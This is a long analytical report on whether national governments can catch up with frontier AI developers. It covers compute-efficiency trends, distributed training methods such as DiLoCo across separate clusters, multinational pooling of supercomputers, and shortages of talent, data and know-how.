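### From a yearly gain to a waiting time

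If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year, it will eventually reach what a state has. The wait is:

years = ln(frontier compute ÷ national compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

The table applies this to three gaps. The largest, 250-fold, is the gap between South Korea's A.X K1 and Grok 4.

| Source of the yearly gain | Gain | Tenfold gap | 100-fold gap | 250-fold gap |
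|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a state with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. Uncertainty about the yearly efficiency gain matters at least as much. Epoch AI's interval for that gain, a factor of 2 to 50, puts the wait for a tenfold gap between 7 months and 3.3 years.

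These figures assume that the state keeps the same chips. If it spends the same amount on new chips each year, it also benefits from better hardware. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Combined with a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, the total is ninefold a year, which shortens the wait to close a tenfold gap from 1.3 years to about one. The training run then adds about three months.

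The most doubtful assumption is that the national team knows the new methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. After allowing for compute and release date, they found that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure may be partly due to its focus on small models, which seem easier to make efficient.

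A lack of know-how lengthens the wait just as a lack of chips does. If a national team needs ten times as much compute as the best developers for the same result, a tenfold gap in compute effectively becomes a 100-fold one. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, the wait then doubles to 2.6 years. Leading labs also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

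Recent catch-up rates also reflect the help that followers got from stronger models, for instance as a source of training text. A state that lost access to those models would catch up more slowly. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can be lost, though open-weight models would remain available.

A further assumption is that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training language models with an old design, the LSTM, and with the transformer, which nearly all current models use. At 10^15 FLOP the modern transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP about a twenty-sixth. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies a more than 20,000-fold saving, most of it from the change of design.

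If that is right, small clusters gain much less from new methods than large ones do. The effect on national training runs is uncertain, since the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and runs like A.X K1 used a million times more. A national cluster may be large enough to use a new method even if it is too small to discover one. In the past, developing and proving the most important advances took a lot of compute, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

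### Why the leaders stay ahead

Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that such falling costs have two effects at once. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone can achieve more with the same budget (the performance effect).

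Suppose a lab, a medium-sized company and a university each spend a fixed amount on training, the lab the most and the university the least. As efficiency improves, the lab is the first to train a model with some new ability, followed by the company and then the university. By then the lab has used the same improvements to build something better, so the ability has spread but the order of the three hasn't changed.

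In practice the lab's lead can also grow, because the largest developers increase their spending fastest. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*. With that growth rate, it is possible to work out the age of the best leading model that a state can match at a given moment:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ (ln(yearly gain) + ln(yearly growth of the leader's compute))

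The next table covers a state that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and never buys another chip, assuming that efficiency improves sixfold and the leader's compute grows fourfold each year.

| Years from now | Leader's compute ÷ state's compute | State's lag | Effective compute of the state's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.7 years | 1 |
| 1 | 40 | 1.2 years | 6 |
| 2 | 160 | 1.6 years | 36 |
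| 3 | 640 | 2.0 years | 216 |

The last column shows effective compute, the amount the state would have needed at the start to train an equally good model. After three years, a run on the same chips has 216 times as much effective compute as at the start. Yet the state has fallen from about eight months behind the leader to two years behind. To keep that gap from growing, it would have to expand its own compute fourfold every year.

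Mertens and colleagues found a similar split in their data. Training compute explained 77 percent of the best model's performance in the earliest period and 88 percent in the latest, when the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold between those periods, while methods shared across the industry made compute only 7.5 times more effective. Efficiency mattered much more well below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in at most a little over two years, or about sixfold per year. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

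The data stop in March 2025. GPT-5 has since weakened the conclusion about the frontier, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 while probably using less training compute. Better methods can therefore advance the frontier too, at least for a time.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a thousand times more compute would gain a developer almost nothing on that task. The same may soon be true of translating forms or sorting letters, and the leaders' further progress would then matter little to a ministry that needs only those tasks.

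### When a fixed level of ability is enough

Whether a state should worry about its lag depends on whether it needs the best model or only a good enough one. In a direct contest, relative ability decides the outcome. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster program earns most of the profit. Cyber defence is also partly a contest, since a defender wants to find flaws in its software before an attacker with a better model does.

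Other uses depend on a model's absolute capability. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears elsewhere. Better models may help with defence, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A state that never catches the leaders could therefore still acquire abilities that matter greatly to its own security and its neighbours'.

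Some of those levels are far below the frontier. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. One H100 could do that much computation in three and a half days. Similar specialised tools could help develop biological weapons, and even the smallest national cluster could train them.

General models of past quality also take less and less compute to train. According to MIRI's trend, training a model to score slightly below GPT-4 took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP by July 2025, or about 110,000 H100-hours. Two or three of the EU's "Fast Lane" awards would cover the final training run. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the extreme possibility that one consumer GPU could eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

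### Testing the estimates against recent models

Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family offer a fairly clean test because the same company made both. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much training compute and did better on the tests that MIRI compared. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it takes more compute to run. This offsets part of the saving in training, and a government with many users would need the extra compute every day.

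South Korea's Motif 3 is the best case from 2026, since its developer published enough detail to estimate its compute. It took about 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and came out in July. Its rate of catch-up depends heavily on which earlier model it matches:

- DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimate. If Motif 3 is about as good, compute requirements fell 3.8-fold in ten months, or about 5 times a year.
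- GPT-5, released in August 2025, took roughly a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, or about 10^26 FLOP. If Motif 3 matches it, requirements fell 100-fold in eleven months, or about 150 times a year.

The DeepSeek comparison is probably a lower bound, because Motif 3's index score suggests it came close to the leaders of August 2025. The GPT-5 comparison overstates Motif 3's efficiency, because Motif 3's compute figure excludes post-training and the model trails larger ones in science and factual knowledge. The true rate for general ability is probably between the two, which fits Epoch AI's guess of 10 and MIRI's median of 16 better than the older figure of 3.

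MIRI's analysis also included a forecast, now due, that by 29 September 2026 a developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP (80 percent interval 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24). Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 (interval 6 × 10^22 to 10^24). Motif 3's compute is inside MIRI's interval and at the upper edge of Shah's, although another developer may have done it with less. Artificial Analysis has since changed how it calculates its index, so comparing scores can't settle the forecast.

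There is much less evidence about particular dangerous skills. The British and American government tests of Kimi K3 show that a follower can reproduce part of a frontier cyber skill, but they did not measure training compute. To estimate how soon a smaller national cluster could train such a model, researchers would need the training compute of the leading models and the follower, and their scores on the same attack.

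## Can several countries train one model across separate clusters?

Distance no longer rules out a joint training run. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and a group of strangers has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. But the internet run took about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and governments have barely begun to try this kind of training on their own machines.

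### What a long link costs

In ordinary training, all copies of a model average their gradients at every step, which takes a fraction of a second inside a good cluster. Suppose instead that the copies are in different countries and each has 500 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient fills 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes:

8 × 10^12 / 10^11 = 80 seconds

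One training step for a model of roughly this size might take 26 seconds, the figure that *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses for a 405-billion-parameter model. The chips would therefore sit idle for three-quarters of the time.

Low-communication training reduces this delay by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. With an exchange every 100 steps, the 80-second delay averages 0.8 seconds a step, or about 3 percent of the time. The table also gives the delay per step for slower links and for updates compressed by the method used in the 72-billion-parameter run.

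| Speed of the link | Exchange at every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 s | 0.8 s | 0.01 s |
| 5 gigabits a second | 1,600 s | 16 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.5 gigabits a second | 16,000 s | 160 s | 2 s |

### One round of DiLoCo

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, from Douillard, Feng and colleagues' *DiLoCo* (2023). One round has five parts:

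1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others. The original experiments mostly used 500 steps.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round and sends out these changes.
4. The sites average the changes.
5. An outer update applies the average to the model from the start of the round, and every site continues from the result.

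If a parameter starts a round at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52, plain averaging sets it to 0.54. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, so it takes earlier rounds into account. If those rounds also raised the parameter, it ends up somewhat above 0.54. Douillard's team got better models this way than with plain averaging.

The original method sends everything in one burst, so it needs a fast link for a short time. A later version splits the model into pieces and sends one piece at a time while the chips keep training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's researchers use 24 pieces and exchange each one once every 24 steps.

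Compression reduces the traffic further. SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes. In the 72-billion-parameter run, each site sorted its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position:

before: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

after: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

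That cuts the amount of data sent 146-fold. The site keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so it eventually sends small changes that persist.

### Do the copies drift apart?

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training the same models on the same amount of text, both in the ordinary way and using DiLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows how much DiLoCo raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

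| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and generally shrinks as the model gets larger. These percentages look tiny, but loss falls very slowly with compute. In the same experiments, the loss from ordinary training was proportional to model size to the power −0.095. Compute rose with the square of model size, so:

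loss ∝ compute^(−0.048)

By this rule, joining four sites, which raises the loss by 0.3 percent, is equivalent to wasting only about 6 percent of the compute. Joining eight, which raises the loss by 1.1 percent, could be equivalent to wasting about 20 percent, or less if the penalty keeps shrinking for larger models.

Results were better in Google's 2026 tests, where training with eight copies matched ordinary training on text and image benchmarks for models of up to 9 billion parameters. But benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so a penalty of this size could easily go unnoticed.

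Results from very small models have been less consistent. In the original experiments, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model slightly beat ordinary training with the same compute. When the American company Prime Intellect repeated the experiment in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), DiLoCo improved more slowly at first and caught up with ordinary training only at the end. The company also trained a model across three countries, an early sign that borders were not a major technical obstacle.

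These comparisons stop at about 10 billion parameters. Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion, and a national consortium would presumably want something larger.

### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger run, which in March 2026 they called the largest of its kind. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join, and a blockchain scheme rewarded participants. The compute figures in the table come from the token formula.

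| Run | Parameters | Sites at once | Steps between exchanges | Time lost to exchanges | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | 18% | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 5.5% | 5 × 10^23 |

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. While training, their chips ran at about a fifth of peak speed, much like those of South Korea's A.X K2, which trained in an ordinary cluster. Distance therefore slowed training very little.

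The account contains an inconsistency. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, or some links were faster. The discrepancy matters little for a national centre with a 100-gigabit link, which could download all 19 in three seconds.

No matching model was trained at a single site for comparison with Covenant-72B, so the effect of distance on its quality is harder to judge. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 against Llama's 84.3. Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from 2023, and better data since then may have hidden some loss of quality from long-distance training. The result is good evidence that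 a long-distance run can produce a decent model, but weak evidence that the model is as good as one trained in a single cluster.

Every participant also has to hold a whole copy of the model. Eight B200s were enough for 72 billion parameters only because the software moved some of the working data off the GPUs when it wasn't needed. Most of the people who joined Covenant-72B could not take part in training a model ten times larger. National clusters have thousands of chips each, so they are much better suited to the method than volunteers.

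### How far can it scale?

Epoch AI distinguishes two kinds of long-distance training, as does *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for monitoring. Either a large company links its own data centres, or many contributors pool their chips over the internet.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run by a single company across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, so that the company wouldn't have to find 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a similar scheme with ten blocks of a gigawatt each. But Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they adopt the method, which suggests that companies with a choice still prefer one site.

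Training runs over the internet are far from that scale. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, released some 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, hardly faster than the four- to fivefold annual growth of the largest runs overall. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that internet training will stay about a thousandfold behind the largest runs. A group of governments could close much of the gap at once, since a single machine like JUPITER has more than 50 times the computing power of the 160 chips used for Covenant-72B.

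### Running one job on several governments' machines

Pooled training is easier to schedule than ordinary training because a site can leave without stopping the others. If Apertus's successor had been a pooled run, other countries' machines could have kept training while another project occupied Alps, and Alps could have caught up by downloading the current model. Covenant-72B's training continued as participants constantly joined and left. At least 70 contributed at some point, with an average of 17 in each round. But the team had to lengthen its training schedule because fewer took part than planned, and a consortium whose members withdrew chips at short notice would have the same problem.

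Supercomputers could also contribute their spare capacity during quiet periods. In a Google test with a small model, adding four copies of the model to the usual four for part of the run cut training time by a quarter without hurting quality.

In Google's simulations, where each chip fails once a year, using separate copies also limited the damage from hardware failures. With 1.2 million chips, a run with eight separate copies spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for an ordinary run. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98 and 88 percent. A national pool is smaller still, so it would gain less.

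Unequal chips are more awkward. JUPITER has GH200s, Leonardo has older A100s, and Finland's LUMI uses AMD chips. Google tested a mixture of two generations of its own chips, in which the slowest copies ran 18 percent behind the fastest:

- When every copy waited for the slowest, the chips spent 16 percent of their time idle.
- When no copy waited, the chips stayed busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7.
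- When the system waited briefly for latecomers, it kept the chips busy and scored 37.0.

Chips from different makers would be harder to combine, because a consortium would have to maintain and test its code for each of them.

Security may be the hardest technical problem for governments. After each exchange, every site has a complete and nearly current copy of the model, so a thief needs to break into only the least protected one. A faulty or hostile site could also damage the shared model. Covenant-72B's system ran quick checks on every contribution and tested whether some improved the model on small samples of text. It also scaled the contributions so that no participant could dominate the average. Allied governments would trust one another more than strangers do, but the same checks would catch honest mistakes.

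*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at a few heavily secured facilities. A few facilities are easier to protect, but the other members would depend on Washington, which many of them want to avoid. Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training would weaken his case.

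### Who would pay for the model and own it?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for countries pooling resources without the United States. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with real AI capabilities but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone.

They argue that it makes sense for countries to share the cost of training, because it is the same however many of them use the model. The cost of inference rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. The 2028 figure is slightly more than Japan's maximum five-year budget for FRONTia. The projection could be too low, since it puts the leading run of 2026 at $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5 billion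 to $10 billion.

The proposal is for a few core facilities, with other sites contributing to them. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, an arrangement that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, partly allows. Options for the finished model include licensing it to members, having a central body run it and give members access, and publishing it. Licensing rights could be equal or depend on what each member contributed.

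Low-communication training would affect that bargain, because if each country trains a copy of the model on its own machines, a government that falls out with the others still has the weights. That makes it hard for one member to cut off another, which is an advantage after the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. It also makes a promise not to publish or sell the model hard to enforce, so members would have to choose their partners carefully.

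Governments could avoid most of the technical trouble by paying for one large machine together, as European countries did with CERN's accelerators. They would have to agree on a host, and the host could shut the machine down. Separate machines lose some efficiency but don't require choosing a host. Abecassis and colleagues lean towards a compromise between the two, because they expect concentrated compute to keep a marginal performance advantage.

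Countries have taken only modest steps towards a joint run. The Blueprint cites a collaboration on federated learning, in which sites train on their own data and share only the updates, between GENCI, the French national computing agency, and the University of Bristol, home of Isambard-AI. DiLoCo, a variant of this method, worked about as well when Douillard and colleagues gave each copy a different kind of text. A country could therefore keep sensitive text at home, but the partners would still need to check what the model reveals, because it can memorise passages. The Franco-British project is useful practice, but it is far from pretraining a large model together.

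OpenEuroLLM is a possible team for a bigger EuroHPC trial because it already has time on four machines in four countries. The consortium could probably afford to train a model across two of them and train the same model on one machine as a control, which would answer the main technical question.

### How much could they pool?

The largest public machines now running in Europe and Japan together have about 58,000 H100-equivalents. This total covers JUPITER, Alps, ABCI 3.0, Isambard-AI, MareNostrum 5, LUMI and Leonardo, and counts each of the older chips in the last two as about a third of an H100. JUPITER provides 40 percent of the total.

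A larger pool might exist in 2028 if Japan completes FRONTia, South Korea's government receives its 50,000 Blackwells and the EU builds five gigafactories of 100,000 chips each. The pool would total 0.9 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, depending on which chips the gigafactories buy. The last column assumes that the chips run at a third of peak speed and that the distance between the clusters causes no loss.

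| Pool or owner | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Seven public machines running now | 58,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Possible European, Japanese and Korean pool, 2028 | 0.9–1.6 million | 2.5–4.6 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| Meta's Hyperion site, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 10^28 |

OpenAI had 30 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as the seven machines have together. If the pool lost a quarter of its compute to the distance between sites, it would deliver about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than twice the current frontier-scale threshold of 5 × 10^25 and about a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. But the run would close all seven machines to other users for over three months. If each government gave a fifth of its machine, the pool would reach only half the threshold in that time.

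As planned, the 2028 pool looks better. If Meta used all of Hyperion for one run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^27, and the pool could pass it even after losing a quarter of its compute. However, the gigafactories are only planned, the Blueprint's date of 2027 for them looks optimistic, and their operators will want to sell much of the computing time. With half the computing time, the pool would be close to the threshold or slightly above it. Most of its chips would also be American-designed and need American approval.

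The method may be useful sooner inside a single country. It could combine India's scattered chips in one 100-day run of up to about 10^26 FLOP, and the Indian government would not need a treaty to try this. But providers would have to agree to give up their chips at the same time, and the run would have to join many more blocks of chips than the two to eight copies of the model used in most of the careful tests.

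## Do people, data and know-how hold countries back more than chips?

Most states lack engineers who have trained a large model, and more chips alone would not change that. The few countries with a proven team, such as South Korea, are shorter of chips than of engineers, mainly because experiments use several times more computing than the final training run.

Sceptics of national buildouts say a typical state could not train a frontier model even with 50,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski make a version of this argument about states that start with little AI capability. They say such a state has no research workforce of its own, can't hire one "at national scale", and can't simply buy the leading labs' accumulated know-how.

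South Korea's government expects about 50,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 125,000 H100s, which would be enough for the final training run of a frontier-scale model. At a third of peak speed, they could deliver 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, seven times the frontier-scale threshold of 5 × 10^25. If a state with that much hardware still failed to train such a model, it would probably lack experienced staff, compute for experiments, data, or methods that the labs don't publish.

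### Experiments take more compute than the final run

Before a developer commits a whole cluster to one run, it trains many smaller models to find out which methods work and whether they still work at larger sizes. It also trains models it never releases and uses chips to generate synthetic training text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The figures for OpenAI come from press reports of investor documents, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from disclosures they made when they went public in January 2026.

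The last two columns of the table apply those shares to a national project. They start from a cluster of 17,600 H100s, which could just finish a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the final run took 9.6 percent of the project's chip time, as at OpenAI, the whole project would take:

100 days / 0.096 ≈ 1,040 days

| Company | Research compute spending in a year | Share for final runs | Project length on 17,600 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
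|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1,040 days | 50,000 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 810 days | 39,000 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 440 days | 21,000 |

A cluster sized only for the final run would therefore take one to three years to produce the model, and the frontier would have moved well ahead by then. With OpenAI's split, finishing within a year takes about 50,000 H100s.

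The table probably overstates what one national model needs, because the companies' experiments also served later models. A follower can also learn from others which methods work and skip some of the tests. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially since MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent without its video models.

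Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI, and its research compute bill was projected to rise from $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025.

Many experiments don't need a large machine. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute used for Moshi, a speech model. In post-training, 60 percent of the compute went to runs of less than one GPU-year (about what 365 GPUs do in a day). Only pretraining had runs above five GPU-years, and those runs took 43 percent of its compute. A country with scattered chips, like India, could do much of its experimenting on them and save its best-connected chips for large tests, though leading models need larger tests than Moshi.

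It is unclear whether a state could make up for missing compute by hiring more researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and reaches opposite answers with two models. In the first, researchers can largely replace compute. The second accounts for experiments growing as frontier AI models grow, and in it extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more compute.

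### Hiring people who have done it before

A national team can be small. Japan's Noetra plans to have about 100 engineers and researchers working on its model. But people who have kept a training run going on thousands of chips are hard to find, because few organisations have done it and the richest of them pay very well. Early-career research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at China's DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

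South Korea's government offered each team in its national tournament about $1.4 million to hire researchers from overseas, and only Upstage accepted, according to Kan and colleagues. At OpenAI's rates, that sum would pay four junior researchers for a year. Some of the other teams may not have needed the help, since SK Telecom, LG and Naver already had experienced staff.

Chinese labs rely more than American labs on training their own people. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience and Chinese labs for 1.6. The Chinese average is 3.4 years among postings that state a figure, so part of the gap comes from vacancies that set no requirement. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese labs' engineering vacancies were for students and recent graduates.

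A smaller country would find this hard to copy, because graduates need experienced colleagues to learn from. In China, 93 percent of the postings with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, where people can move between several strong labs without leaving the city.

Migration of AI talent has become more favourable to other countries. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026). The United States still has the most AI researchers and developers, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person, with about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with about 22 in Italy. These counts include anyone who publishes or patents in AI, so they are a poor measure of how many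 people could run a large training job.

### Buying data

Money solves more of the data problem than the staff problem. South Korea spent about $45 million on training data in the first round of its tournament. Most of it went to Korean companies for books, news articles and video broadcasts, which the government shared with all the teams along with some public records. Each team also received about $2 million to buy its own data. Upstage then agreed to buy Daum, an old web portal that handles barely 1 percent of the country's searches, partly as a source of Korean text, according to The Korea Herald's *Upstage bets on full home-grown AI stack as Korea pushes 'sovereign AI'*.

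Licensed local text probably helps most with local uses, such as writing good Korean or answering questions about Korean law. For general ability, a team can start from large free datasets, as Motif did. SK Telecom had more text than it could use, so data wasn't its tightest limit. Countries whose languages have few books and websites are in a worse position, because there is little text for their governments to license.

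Distillation from a stronger model is another source of training text. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models distilled from it. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the 32-billion-parameter version 62.1 percent and the 1.5-billion-parameter version 33.8 percent. About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

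This source of data depends on the stronger model's owner. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, and Anthropic could try to block any state-backed team that did the same. A team using open-weight models is less likely to be blocked. Stanford HAI says synthetic text has not replaced real text in pretraining.

### Learning what the labs don't publish

The leading labs' growing secrecy seems to delay followers more than it stops them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1.

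Followers still lose ground during the delay. Even a team that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months for its own training run, and Epoch AI points out that the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy useful ideas from followers, especially those that publish their models.

Practical skill is harder to copy than a published method. With the published Swiss and Korean accounts, a new national team wouldn't have to discover every fault itself, but it would still have to recognise the same faults on a different machine.

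### Small teams that did well and rich ones that didn't

Motif is good evidence that skill can make up for a lack of chips, since its model outscored those of three rivals with the same government allocation. Motif already had relevant experience, though, because it grew out of a company that makes AI infrastructure software. DeepSeek's R1 is a similar case. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests.

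China's AI companies generally have plenty of skilled staff but too few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet according to Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average and never by more than 14. Skilled teams can apparently stay within about a year of the leaders with much less compute, but they haven't overtaken them.

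Chips were also not the main shortage for some companies. xAI trained Grok 4 with roughly five times the compute estimated for GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire first Colossus data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. xAI may have had too few customers to fill its machines, but it would have had a strong reason to keep the chips if it could have used them to build a clearly better model than its rivals'.

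Meta had about a million H100-equivalents for its leading AI lab at the end of 2025 and offered top researchers very high pay, but in May 2026 it was still trying to catch up. Its experience shows that extra chips don't guarantee a better model. But Meta could already train large models, so its experience doesn't show how a complete beginner would do.

### Can AI agents replace missing staff?

Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs with little supervision, now do much of the routine work in the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI staff say agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that help researchers fix their experiments now get fewer requests, and one has stopped its help sessions.

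That should help national teams, since inexperienced engineers struggle with faults in large training systems. The price is manageable for a government. OpenAI's median researcher uses over $600 of agent computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 in a working year. At that rate, a team of 100 would use about $15 million a year, while the chip time for pretraining A.X K2 would cost about $6 million.

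Agents still need skilled people. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Planning what to research made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that if agents can do only some parts of research, the parts left to people limit the whole process. A state without experienced researchers would be short of people to choose the experiments and judge the results.

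The leaders probably gain more from agents. They can use their best models before anyone else, and they don't pay list prices for their own. Agents also make it easy to run more experiments, which increases the need for chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. In April, Epoch AI described the leaders' advantage from agents as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. A national team can therefore become much better by using agents and still fall further behind the leaders.

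### Which countries lack what

A state that has never pretrained a large model is held back most by a lack of experienced people. A government can order chips with one contract, but a team needs several training runs to learn to use thousands of them. The state could start with runs the size of A.X K2's, or join another country's project, before paying for a frontier-sized cluster. If it bought 50,000 chips first, most of them would do inference or sit idle.

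The United Arab Emirates is different because its researchers have already trained Falcon from scratch. They need control over a large block of the chips in their country more than they need additional chips for foreign tenants.

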